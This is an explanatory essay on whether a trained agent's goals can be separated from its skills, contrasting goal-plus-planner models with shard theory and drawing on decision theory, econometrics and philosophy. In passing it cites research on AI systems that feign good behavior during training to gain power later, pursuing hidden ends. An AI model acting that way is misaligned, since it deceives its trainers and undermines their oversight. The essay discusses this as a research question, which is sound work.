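# Contextually activated heuristics: are an agent's values separable from its skills?

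## Two descriptions of what a trained agent has learned

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, by letting it act and scoring the results. With enough training, the agent usually does what its trainers intended, but researchers disagree about what it has learned. In the factored model, the agent has a goal and a separate, general ability to pursue goals, which could also serve a different goal. In the bundled model, the agent has many heuristics, rules of thumb that particular situations trigger, and each heuristic contains both a motive and the skill that serves it. Psychologists ask a closely related question when they try to distinguish habits from actions aimed at an outcome in animals and people.

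### How reward changes a policy

Suppose engineers train a robot in a simulated flat to fetch a ball. Every trial starts with the robot in the hall and the ball somewhere on the kitchen floor. The ball is the only red object in the flat. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it drops the ball on a mat in the hall before time runs out, and 0 otherwise.

The robot's policy is the rule that maps its situation to its actions: given what the camera shows, how likely the robot is to turn left, roll forward or close its gripper. A neural network computes these probabilities, and they depend on a great many adjustable numbers, the network's parameters. Reinforcement is the step in which the learning algorithm uses the reward to alter those parameters. In the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, a widely used group of algorithms, the change after one trial is

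Δθ = α · G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the parameters, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ at step t, G is the trial's total reward and α is a small step size. The gradient ∇ is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely in that situation, and G scales the size of the change. After a successful fetch, the algorithm nudges the parameters towards making each of the trial's actions more likely, whereas a failure with G = 0 leaves the parameters unchanged.

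Reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier. From this, Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward changes an agent's parameters but does not necessarily become something the agent cares about. Turner expects that trained agents mostly will not care about reward, although people often speak as if they were trying to get it, and suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its associations with pleasure.

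Rewarding whole trials is crude, because a successful trial includes many actions that had nothing to do with its success. Working out which actions deserve the credit is called credit assignment, a problem for which *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) cites a 1961 paper by Minsky. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that policy-gradient algorithms make actions that precede a reward more likely whether or not those actions helped cause it. If the robot bumps a chair on its way to a successful fetch, it becomes a little more likely to bump chairs. Algorithms can also penalize the wrong actions. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) describes an agent on a grid that walks through three squares of fire, picks up a diamond and then receives a large negative total reward. A typical algorithm makes all of these actions less likely, and because it weights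 actions near the end more heavily, it discourages picking up the diamond more than walking into the fire.

Mistakes of this sort tend to cancel out, though sometimes very slowly. The robot bumps chairs in failed trials as well as successful ones, so over thousands of trials the bumping receives no net credit.

All this concerns credit among actions, which the literature calls temporal credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes it from structural credit assignment, the question of which network parameters deserve credit. The factored and bundled models disagree about the structural question, because they differ on which internal computations a reward strengthens. Turner illustrates this question with a person who eats pizza with friends and enjoys the taste. Beforehand, the person may have thought that the evening would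 be fun, that the shop was nearby, and that they should bring a slice within reach to their mouth. On Turner's account, the reward makes many of these thoughts more likely to recur in similar situations.

That story is about people, and it applies only loosely to neural networks. The formula above adjusts parameters to change the probabilities of actions, and it has no term for thoughts. Turner originally claimed in the essay that policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that came before the reward, but withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022 and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

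What an agent learns from rewards also depends on its starting point. The robot may begin with random parameters, but developers train a language model to predict text before they apply reinforcement learning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in a 2026 post that accurate prediction requires rich patterns of cognition. Later rewards then act on a network that already has many patterns to strengthen.

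### One robot under both models

Once training has succeeded, an observer can describe the robot using the factored model. In this description, the robot wants the ball on the mat. It also has a world model, meaning internal knowledge of what follows from each action, which it uses to work out how to get the ball there.

An observer who favors the bundled model would describe the same robot as a set of rules. When the robot is in the hall with an empty gripper, it heads for the kitchen door. When a red patch appears, it steers to keep the patch in the center of its view. When the patch is large and low, it closes the gripper. When the gripper is full, it returns to the hall and lets go over the mat. Turner gives a similar rule for a robot that tidies up: if the trash detector fires near the middle of the visual field, grab. This rule combines the pull towards trash with the skill of grabbing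 it, and has no separate entry for what the robot wants. Shard theory, a worked-out version of the bundled model, starts from rules like these.

On every training trial, both descriptions can exactly match the robot's movements as it leaves the hall, finds the ball, grips it and brings it back. Two robots, one built each way, would therefore earn identical rewards, and more trials of the same kind would not favor either. More data can show that bumping the chair is irrelevant, because bumps accompany some successes and some failures, but it can't do the same for redness or the kitchen, which accompany every success. Turner makes this point about a goal that happens to be the only red object in training, where selecting agents for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. If anything favors one kind of solution, it must be something other than reward,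 such as which kind the network can represent more easily or which it finds first.

The tie lasts only as long as the training situations keep these things together. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which an agent trained and those it meets later. Suppose a trial starts with the ball already on the mat. A robot that wants the ball there, and sees it there, has nothing left to do. A robot made of rules might set off for the kitchen because it is in the hall with an empty gripper, or it might pick the ball up and put it down again because it sees a red patch. Which it does depends on the relative strength of the two cues, which the bundled model alone does not specify. Or suppose someone shuts the kitchen door but leaves open a longer route by the balcony. The factored robot will take the balcony route if its world model includes it. The bundled robot will keep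 pushing at the door unless it learned a rule for closed doors in training.

Other shifts are less informative. If we put a red cushion in the hall, the bundled robot may well fetch it, but so may a factored robot whose goal turned out to be "red thing on the mat". Fetching the wrong object shows that training left the aim ambiguous, but it doesn't show whether aim and skill are separate.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, sort failures under distribution shift into two kinds. In capability misgeneralization, the agent acts incompetently in the new situation. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues a high-level goal other than the intended one. They cite agents that learned to collect keys to open boxes in a game where keys were scarce, and that kept collecting them when keys outnumbered boxes and most were useless. The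 distinction is easy to draw for a factored agent, in which either the goal or the ability can be at fault, but harder to draw for a bundle of heuristics. When the robot rolls smoothly into an empty kitchen while the ball sits on the mat behind it, one could describe that as incompetence or as skilled pursuit of being in kitchens, and the difference seems to be mostly a matter of wording.

### Fitting behavior and describing structure

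The two descriptions can also make claims of different strength. Saying that the robot behaves as if it wanted the ball on the mat means only that this assumption predicts its movements, while saying that it has a goal inside it, separate from its abilities, is a structural claim about how the network produces those movements. Ngo and colleagues' definition of an internally represented goal is structural because it requires the agent to consistently choose actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favored set of outcomes. A lookup table that listed the right move for each training situation would fit the as-if description but would not meet this definition.

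Researchers dispute how far as-if descriptions can go. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its choices well. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze scores high. But in a maze without cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering fits the assumption as well as any other behaviour. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's path may not show whether it is seeking this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. They argue that looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty, because the investigator must still distinguish a goal such as winning a tennis match from the narrower goal of winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness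 describes the fit between a formal model and a system, and cannot be considered objective.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer one definite goal from behavior in one setting. It seems less damaging to a comparison between two proposed structures. The factored and bundled models can make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter moves the ball or alters the network, and one of them will fit the results worse. But the argument does mean that we can't treat good predictions in the training flat as evidence of a goal inside the robot.

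Some measurements implicitly assume one of the two descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates an agent's capabilities in controlled tasks and then measures how fully the agent uses them for a given goal. The calculation assumes that an ability observed in one task remains available in another, which is doubtful if the bundled model is right.

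### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. Governments were forecasting the effects of new measures with equations fitted to decades of data on spending, investment and prices. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such equations could forecast well in the short run and still be worthless for comparing government policies. People choose their decision rules (what reinforcement-learning researchers call policies) to suit their circumstances, so a new government policy changes those rules and the equations that summarize them.

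Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explains the idea through American football, in which a team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball ten yards. He imagines that over four games Houston kicks the ball away on fourth down in its own territory 100, 93, 100 and 100 percent of the time. Someone who doesn't understand football could use this record to predict that Houston will do the same next week against a new opponent. But that prediction would fail if the league announced that teams will have six downs.

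Lucas's own example of household spending shows how the error arises. A consumer spends a fixed share k of what she regards as her permanent income, the steady income equal in value to everything she expects to earn. An economist cannot observe expectations. The fitted equation therefore estimates them from current and past income, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each period further back. While her income keeps fluctuating in the old way, the equation works well. Now the government credibly promises her an extra amount x in every future period. She understands the promise and raises her spending by kx at once. The equation registers the change only as the extra income accumulates in the record, and n periods after the start its forecast, once the sum in Lucas's formula is worked out, is an increase of

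kx · (1 − βλⁿ⁺¹)

where β is the rate at which she discounts the future. With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.7, to take illustrative values, the equation predicts about 34 percent of the true effect in the first period and 89 percent five periods later. For a constant supplement the error dies away. For one that grows exponentially, Lucas shows, it generally never does.

These mistakes can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of investment tax credits by assuming that firms expected each change to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to make purchases earlier. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then present for one would have about 4.5 times the effect given by the standard estimate, though he expected that modeling delays more realistically would lower this figure somewhat.

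The parallel with the robot is close, except that Lucas's consumer is a factored agent. Her preferences stay fixed, and when she learns of the new regime, she changes her behavior to keep satisfying them. If she were a bundle of spending heuristics, the old equation might have kept working, at least until experience reshaped those heuristics. Likewise, a Houston team made up of triggered responses would still kick on fourth down under the new rules. We can therefore mispredict an agent in new conditions either by projecting its old behavior when it has a stable goal and will adapt, or by projecting its supposed goal when it has only the old behavior. Lucas also stresses that his argument requires people to understand the change. A factored agent that has not noticed the new rules will look just like an agent acting from habit.

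A forecast can also fail without anyone having adapted. Hendry (2000) attributes failures of economic forecasting to large, unanticipated shifts in the fixed components of the system, such as long-run averages, and denies that the Lucas critique explains them. Similarly, a description fitted to a trained agent may fail after a shift for reasons that have little to do with the agent's goals, for example because the lighting is unlike anything its camera has recorded before.

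### What depends on the choice

If the factored model is right, one can predict what an agent will do in new conditions by identifying its goal and asking what would serve it, whereas on the bundled model one has to ask which cues the new conditions share with training. The models also differ on how to correct an agent. A factored agent has something like a goal slot, which engineers could in principle rewrite while leaving the agent's abilities intact. Ngo and colleagues point out a danger of this separation in agents that plan with a learned world model, which is that if the goal is wrong, a better world model makes the agent pursue it more competently. A bundled agent has no single part to repair, so engineers would have to find and retrain the heuristics that carry the unwanted motive. Since the same heuristics carry the skill, the robot might stop chasing red cushions only by getting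 worse at picking things up.

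## What it means for goals and skills to be separable

To see what having a goal slot would involve, it helps to write the factored model down exactly. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, supplies the formula:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · u(s′)

Here s is the agent's present situation, a is an action it could take, and s′ is a situation that could result. T is the world model, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability it assigns to s′ if the agent takes action a in situation s. The utility u gives each possible result a number, which is higher the better that result fits the agent's goal. An action's expected utility is the sum (Σ), over all possible results, of each result's utility times its probability. The planner picks the action with the highest expected utility (argmax), written a*. When a task takes many steps, a stands for a whole plan and s′ for the situation at the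 end of it.

Suppose the utility function u of the robot in the flat assigns 1 to the ball lying on the mat and 0 to everything else. Its world model T gives a 0.9 chance of success through the kitchen door and 0.7 by the balcony, so the robot uses the door. If someone shuts the door and the robot notices, T gives that route no chance of success, and the same planner with the same u picks the balcony. If the owners now want the ball in the bath, engineers only have to change u, because the robot already knows how doors and grippers work.

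*Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might feign good behavior during training to gain power later, describes this arrangement as a "goal slot" joined to a "goal-pursuing engine". In the formula, u fills the slot, while T and the planner belong to the engine. Carlsmith observes that people who discuss AI risk usually take this arrangement for granted. They compare systems with different goals and roughly equal abilities, and they assume that training can rewrite the slot and so smoothly redirect the whole engine towards a new goal.

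An agent that really works this way has what Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness. In messy goal-directedness, the agent's pursuit of goals emerges from "a tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires, and so on", and it is hard to say where its final goals stop and its subgoals, abilities and beliefs begin. Messy goal-directedness is close to the bundled model. Carlsmith admits he isn't fully clear on the distinction. One difficulty is that even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that don't pursue anything by themselves.

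Carlsmith relates it to an older contrast, named after *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp known for routines that look purposeful until an experimenter interferes with them. A sphex-ish system relies on heuristics that stop serving its apparent goal when circumstances change slightly. He treats this as a spectrum and puts people somewhere in the middle. People can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first attempt after hearing it described, which suggests a general ability to reason about means. But much of the time they act on impulse or follow rules of thumb, such as "honesty is the best policy", without calculating each time whether honesty serves their ends. The contrast doesn't exactly match the one between clean and messy because, as he notes, automatic behavior can still adapt well to new conditions.

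### Three senses of separability

People who call an agent's goals and skills separable might mean one of three claims. The descriptive claim is that the agent's behavior can be described as a goal plus an ability. The structural claim is that distinct parts inside the agent hold the goal and the ability. The independence claim is that one can change while the other stays the same. The descriptive claim can be true when the other two are false.

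A lookup table shows this. Suppose engineers record what a factored robot does in every situation that could arise in the flat, and copy the record into a second robot as an enormous table with a row for each situation. The second robot also takes the balcony route when someone shuts the door, because the table has a row for that. It behaves like the first robot in every situation, but it has no u and no T. To get it to take the ball to the bath, the engineers would have to rewrite every row in which the destination matters.

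The structural claim does not guarantee independence either. Suppose a third robot has a memory cell that names its destination and a chart, learned in training, of how far each spot in the flat is from the mat. It carries the ball toward spots that the chart marks as closer to the mat, and lets go when its camera shows the place named in the cell. The cell and the chart are distinct parts, but the robot's navigation skill serves only the goal of reaching the mat. If engineers write "bath" in the cell, the robot will still carry the ball to the mat, then stand there holding it because its camera does not show the bath. Reinforcement-learning agents often learn something similar to the chart, called a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation.

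An agent's goals can also be independent of its skills without being stored in an identifiable part of the agent. An employer can redirect a worker to a new task with one sentence, but that tells us very little about where the worker's brain stores the task.

Testing the structural claim requires examining an agent's internals, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will reveal much. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other networks to identify each one's task from its raw weights. The second set of networks did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard attribute to multiple realizability, meaning that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They also point out that a mouse searching for cheese may internally represent only something yellow, so that part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse.

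The experiment is weak evidence against goal slots, though. A network that sorts points into two groups has no world model and compares no plans, so nothing in it corresponds to the formula's u. And even if two networks store their goals in different codes, each could still have its own slot. A better test would alter a candidate slot and see what changes. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about goals.

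### Why behavior cannot settle the split

An observer who knows the robot's entire policy, and so can predict every movement it would make in any situation, still cannot deduce its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner more broadly than the formula above does, as any function p that maps a goal to a policy, so a planner can be excellent, biased or perverse. They represent the goal as a reward function, but a utility function u will do here. The observer knows the policy π and must find the right pair of p and u among all those for which p(u) = π.

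Take the robot at the moment when it must choose among three options:

| Option | Expected value of u | Expected value of −u |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ball through the kitchen door | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Fetch the ball by the balcony | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |

A robot with utility u and a perfect planner looks for the highest number in the middle column and goes through the door. A second robot has the opposite utility, −u, so the ball on the mat is the worst possible result for it. Its planner is perversely bad and always picks the option with the lowest expected utility, so it looks for the lowest number in the right-hand column and also goes through the door. If someone shuts the door, both entries in the top row become 0 and both robots take the balcony. They will act identically in any other flat, because the option with the highest expected u always has the lowest expected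 −u.

This ambiguity is worse than the usual ones in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer goals from behavior. Doubling every utility or adding 5 to each leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Other ambiguities remain even when the observer knows how the environment works and how the agent plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that an expert's behavior in one environment reveals its reward function only up to a potential, a quantity attached to each situation. For example, a bonus for entering the kitchen doesn't affect behavior if a penalty for leaving it cancels the bonus. Watching the agent in enough different environments can resolve such ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this need not help when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

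Their first theorem is broader, and its proof takes one line. For any policy π, there is a planner that always produces π whatever goal it receives, so every goal is compatible with the behavior. This explanation attributes the behavior entirely to the robot's ability. The observer can also attribute it entirely to the goal, by crediting the robot with a goal of doing exactly what π prescribes in each situation and a planner that simply takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Both explanations fit the robot with the enormous table. The descriptive claim is therefore true of any agent unless we restrict what counts as a planner, for example by requiring it to be reasonably competent at achieving many different goals.

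Someone who makes this mistake while trying to help the agent could end up working against it. A helper who thinks the robot's goal is −u will hide the ball. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy a helper adopts, the agent might have a goal for which that policy falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

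When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. By this measure the perverse pair is almost as simple as the sensible one, because adding two minus signs takes very little code. They also argue that the sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the extreme pairs, because it would have to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

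That last argument is much less secure than the theorem, and the paper presents the argument's conclusion as a conjecture. A sensible account can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. If brains contain something like a goal and a planner, a program with those parts may be the shortest one, and the extreme pairs, which have to include the whole policy somewhere, would be longer. But the difference would be small and depend on the programming language, so simplicity would be an unreliable basis for choosing between them.

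People nonetheless attribute goals to one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some "normative assumptions" that did not come from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. As a more practical remedy, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting behavior on tasks where researchers already know the reward, and learning from it how goals and behavior correspond. This should work well for agents that plan the same way whatever their goal. But we might learn little about how a bundled agent pursues an unknown reward by watching it pursue a known one.

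Looking inside an agent helps only if we know how to label what we find. *Learning human preferences*, an essay that builds on the Occam's razor paper, imagines having an agent's full program without the module names. Two modules take in observations and send signals to a third, which selects actions. We could label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", or swap the labels, and a diagram of the modules would look the same. The essay proposes adding assumptions about preferences, for instance that they change more slowly than beliefs. A commenter on the essay objects that separating preferences from skills often makes a description much simpler. When two hockey teams switch ends for the second period, it is much easier to say that each now attacks the other goal than to describe all their movements again. The reply is that a division people find simple might not be simple for an agent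 without a human understanding of minds, and that this needs empirical study.

The ambiguity between the sensible pair and the perverse pair matters little for choosing between the factored and bundled models, because both pairs have a goal and a planner. They also predict the same behavior everywhere, so an engineer who wants to redirect the robot can use either, as long as the signs match. It matters much more that a factored agent and a table can have the same policy. In practice no one knows an agent's whole policy, so its behavior in new situations, such as when the kitchen door is shut, can still provide evidence. But only intervening on the agent's internals can show directly whether its goal can change while its skill stays the same.

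Even if an agent's goals and skills are perfectly separable, it can be unpredictable in new situations, because its past behavior may not reveal its world model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments whose outcomes also depend on blood pressure. The AI's goal is known, it plans perfectly, and it knows that the first treatment succeeds in 60 percent of its present patients and the second in 40 percent. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that make identical predictions about the present patients but different ones about the new patients. Under one model, the first treatment would succeed in 80 percent of the new cases and the second in 20 percent, so the AI would choose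 the first. Under the other, the figures are 40 and 80 percent, so it would choose the second. An observer who has only watched the AI treat the original patients cannot know which model it has.

Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which an observer can rule out at least some of the choices an agent might make after a distribution shift. This is easier when the new situation was already common in training. Their result is a reason not to read too much into failed predictions. An agent that behaves unexpectedly after a shift may have a stable goal and plan well, but believe something about the new situation that its earlier behavior never revealed.

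### Degrees of bundling

Goals and skills can be partly separable. A motive and a skill can depend on each other in several ways, each of which can be strong or weak.

The same cue may activate both a goal and a skill. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who doesn't want a cookie until they walk by the jar, and then grabs one without having decided to. Sharing a trigger does not by itself limit the skill to that goal, since the same person can reach for the jar to pass it to a guest.

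Goals and skills may also be linked through attention, when what an agent cares about determines what it notices and therefore how well it performs. A nurse who is fond of a patient may notice a change in breathing that an equally well-trained but indifferent colleague misses. Without that fondness, the nurse would perform worse, even with the same medical knowledge.

A motive and a skill may also share a learning history, in which the same rewards built both and the agent has only practiced the skill to serve that motive. In a neural network, the two may then rely on the same parameters, and training away one could damage the other. But a skill learned this way can still come to serve a different motive. Someone who learned to cook to please a spouse can cook for a living after the divorce.

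Carlsmith uses two applicants for a job on a factory farm to illustrate how values and abilities can mix. They are equally intelligent, strong and fit. Bob is a compassionate animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal welfare causes. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money, but loves doing factory farming tasks as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith expects Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob would push the animals into their cages less roughly, and horror and disgust would distract him however hard he tried.

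Bob's goals and skills are linked mostly through his attention. The sight of a frightened animal distracts him from the work, but his general abilities are as good as Fred's. If both men loaded crates of the same weight and shape, we would expect Bob to keep up.

A defender of the factored model has a good explanation for Bob's behavior even when the animals are there. Bob may have two goals, to earn money for animal causes and to avoid hurting the animals in front of him, and his u gives weight to both. An agent with that utility would also handle the animals gently and lose time, even if its goals and skills were fully separable. Raising the stakes might show whether Bob is trading off two goals or his compassion is interfering with his skill. Suppose Bob learned that working at Fred's pace for a day would save a million other animals. If he had only been trading off two goals, he should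 now match Fred. If he still fumbled because he couldn't stop looking at the animals, no weighting of goals would explain it. Most people would probably expect some fumbling, but this is a guess about an imaginary case.

Carlsmith also gives counterexamples. Spies work effectively inside governments they despise, some people take hedge fund jobs to give their earnings to charity, and many people work just for the money. Their skills evidently serve goals unrelated to the work itself. These cases rule out the idea that human skills generally need their own built-in motive, but they don't show that skills and motives are cleanly separate. Intelligence services presumably select people who can bear the strain, and people who can't stand a job tend to leave it, so we mostly see the cases where separation worked. Trading shares also rarely provokes the kind of feeling that caging animals provokes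 in Bob.

According to Carlsmith, if values and abilities mix, an AI system that performs its training tasks only as a means to some hidden end may perform them worse than one that values the tasks for themselves. In that case, a small adjustment also might not be enough to give a system a new goal, because training would have to alter the heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention that went with the old one. He leaves open how strong these effects would be.

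### Are an agent's categories part of its goal?

Before a planner can use the formula, it needs a list of actions to compare and a list of possible results to evaluate. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that, for agents like us, what could happen can't be separated from what would be good. This challenges the seemingly natural view that both lists belong in the world model.

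Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks, "should I have meat or dairy?" If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have chosen a different meal. Aronowitz calls the set of categories that an agent uses in planning its state space, and holds that part of Masha's old way of valuing survives in her state space.

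Aronowitz contrasts people with a robot that finds its way through hedge mazes. The robot's designers first fix what it gets rewarded for, such as a quick escape. They then choose the state space that leads to the best plans, net of computing costs. A simple floor plan will probably do, whereas a robot for trimming hedges would need to represent their height. The robot's state space merely reflects its goal, because anyone who knew the reward, the mazes and the computing costs could work out which state space the designers should choose. Aronowitz argues that human state spaces differ in two respects. They contain information about a person's values that one could not derive from the person's current explicit values, and this information has intelligible sources of its own, such as upbringing and culture. She concludes that a person's valuing consists partly in their state space.

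Aronowitz draws her evidence mainly from research on how people divide experience into events. In one experiment, Gerwien and von Stutterheim asked French and German speakers to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press when a moving person changed direction, a change that French tends to mark with a new verb. This supports the claim that people do not build their categories from scratch to suit their current goals. It is much weaker evidence that the categories contain values, because the key presses reveal little about what the viewers cared about. Masha's case would show that categories contain values, but Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for past values in present state spaces. She infers that they exist from findings that memories preserve old divisions and are often slow to update.

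A defender of the factored model can accept all the evidence and still deny that categories are values, by arguing that u ranks possible results while the state space determines which ones the agent considers. Suppose a friend offers Masha a cheeseburger. If she ranks it purely by taste and cost and eats it without reluctance, her old categories affected which lunches occurred to her but not how much she wanted them. Only her planning habits are out of date. Aronowitz herself restricts the argument to agents with limited computing power, and notes that in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of an act does not depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The defender can therefore count a poor state space as a limit on ability, like a short memory.

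Aronowitz replies with the case of Hamza, who always picks whichever option is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters more to birds, so he chooses badly. The defender would say that Hamza cares fully about birds but plans poorly. Aronowitz would say that he is ambivalent about birds if he consistently fails to think in categories that matter to them. She sees an advantage in this view because an ambivalent person can become consistent by changing either what he cares about or the categories he thinks in. Someone who picks up a bird lover's categories from his brother would then have some reason to start caring about birds. She is not sure whether readers will find this intuitive, and the defender's account of Hamza seems at least as natural.

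The defender's reply keeps the old categories out of u by assigning them to the agent's abilities, but this weakens the independence claim. If Masha's abilities still reflect her former goal, then changing u alone did not give her the mind of someone who had always been secular. Similarly, if the robot learned its world model entirely from fetching balls, it may have no category for vases. If engineers later wanted to add "don't break the vase" to u, none of the results in T would include a broken vase, so they would have to teach the robot about vases before the new goal could have any effect.

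## Shard theory: values as influences that situations switch on

The bundled model needs an explanation of how motives and skills become joined. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one for humans in 2022, called shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, illustrates the theory with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, their brain produces a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a friendship shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations.

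Pope and Turner use "value" for any context-dependent influence on decisions. This is broader than ordinary usage, and they admit that few people would list donuts among their values. It is also narrower in one respect, because someone who sincerely believes that giving to charity is good, but never feels any pull to give, does not value charity in this sense. Philosophers would more often call a value of this kind a desire.

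The theory is about people, but its developers created it to learn about AI. In an interview with Pope, the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) introduced it as a perspective focused on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime.

### Assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out mostly random. Genes may determine which regions exist and roughly how they connect, but most local circuits have to form through experience. From this, Pope and Turner infer that genes can't directly specify most human values. To make people fear death, for example, the genome would have to link fear to the concept of death, but each brain forms that concept itself, in a place that genes can't specify in advance.

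They also assume that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense and think next, and adjusting itself when a prediction is wrong. These predictions range from whether an edge will appear at some point in the visual field to whether an approaching figure will turn out to be a friend. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the data themselves supply the right answers.

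Their remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Hard-wired circuits in the brainstem and midbrain produce rewards, which make the thoughts and routines that led to them more likely to recur in similar contexts. Pope and Turner don't commit to a particular algorithm. They use "context" to mean mental context, since a circuit deep in the brain responds to signals from other circuits, not directly to the outside world. Vividly imagining a cake could therefore activate some of the influences that seeing one does.

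Pope and Turner consider all this fairly mainstream, but shard theory depends heavily on the claim about random wiring. One argument for that claim is that people care about many things that didn't exist while human brains were evolving. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* gives the examples of regional traditions and photographs of one's past, and tentatively endorses the view that people learn their values from scratch. The examples make a gene for treasuring photographs very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against the view that genes install a concern for one's family, which then extends to pictures of it.

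### How a baby comes to value juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. They suppose the baby's genes provide a simple circuit that produces a reward when the taste buds detect sugar and the baby is hungry. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The reward makes the baby more likely to do the same in similar situations, and after some repetition the baby has the rule "if a juice pouch is in the center of view, move an arm towards it."

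The bundled robot was made up of rules like this one, and at this stage the baby is little more than a set of trained reflexes. Its behavior can't yet depend on whether there is juice behind it.

Meanwhile, the baby has been learning a rough world model through prediction. Suppose this model represents a juice pouch behind the baby. The baby happens to turn around, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the old reflex. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so the baby becomes more likely to turn around when its world model places juice behind it. Over many episodes like this, rules that once responded only to what the baby saw come to respond to what it believes.

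Planning develops in a similar way. By learning to predict its own sensations, the brain has already learned what its movements bring about. A rule such as "if this movement will bring juice into view, make it" uses that knowledge, and rewards strengthen the rule. Other rewards have by now created other shards, such as one concerned with friendly adults. A hungry baby that keeps turning between the juice and an adult gets neither, so learning discourages this dithering, and the baby gets better at settling on one course of action.

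Pope and Turner describe how shards affect this process as bidding. The juice shard bids for a plan when its activity makes the brain more likely to adopt that plan, given that the world model predicts juice as a result. It may also bid against plans that leave the juice behind. They give no formula, but a simple version of the idea would be

a* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ(c) · bᵢ(a, T)

Here c is the mental context, wᵢ(c) is how strongly that context activates shard i, and bᵢ(a, T) is how far shard i favors or opposes plan a, given what the world model T predicts. If the juice shard favors reaching for the pouch by 3 and the adult shard favors reaching for the adult by 2, then with equal weights the baby reaches for the pouch. If the adult smiles and the adult shard's weight doubles, the baby reaches for the adult instead, although its knowledge and past rewards haven't changed.

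In this version, the theory comes close to the factored model. If the weights never changed and each b was an expected utility, the whole sum would also be an expected utility, and the baby would be maximizing a single fixed u. Only the dependence of the weights on context prevents this. *Shard Theory*, David Udell's August 2022 overview, goes further and treats shards as the form a utility function takes in a trained agent of limited size, with each shard supplying one term. On Udell's view, shards that negotiated perfectly would together behave much like a utility maximizer. Whether agents move in that direction as they become more competent is a separate question.

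Pope and Turner stress that the juice shard bids for juice, not reward. The computations that helped the baby get the juice involved its concept of a juice pouch. None of them had the form "do whatever activates the sugar circuit", so the reward could not strengthen a computation of that kind. Suppose someone offers an adult who likes juice an operation to implant a wire that would stimulate the sugar circuit directly. The adult's world model predicts that they would drink less juice afterwards, so the juice shard bids against the operation. Udell similarly explains why most people who know how rewarding heroin would be still avoid it. They foresee that the drug would strengthen a new shard at the expense of everything else they care about.

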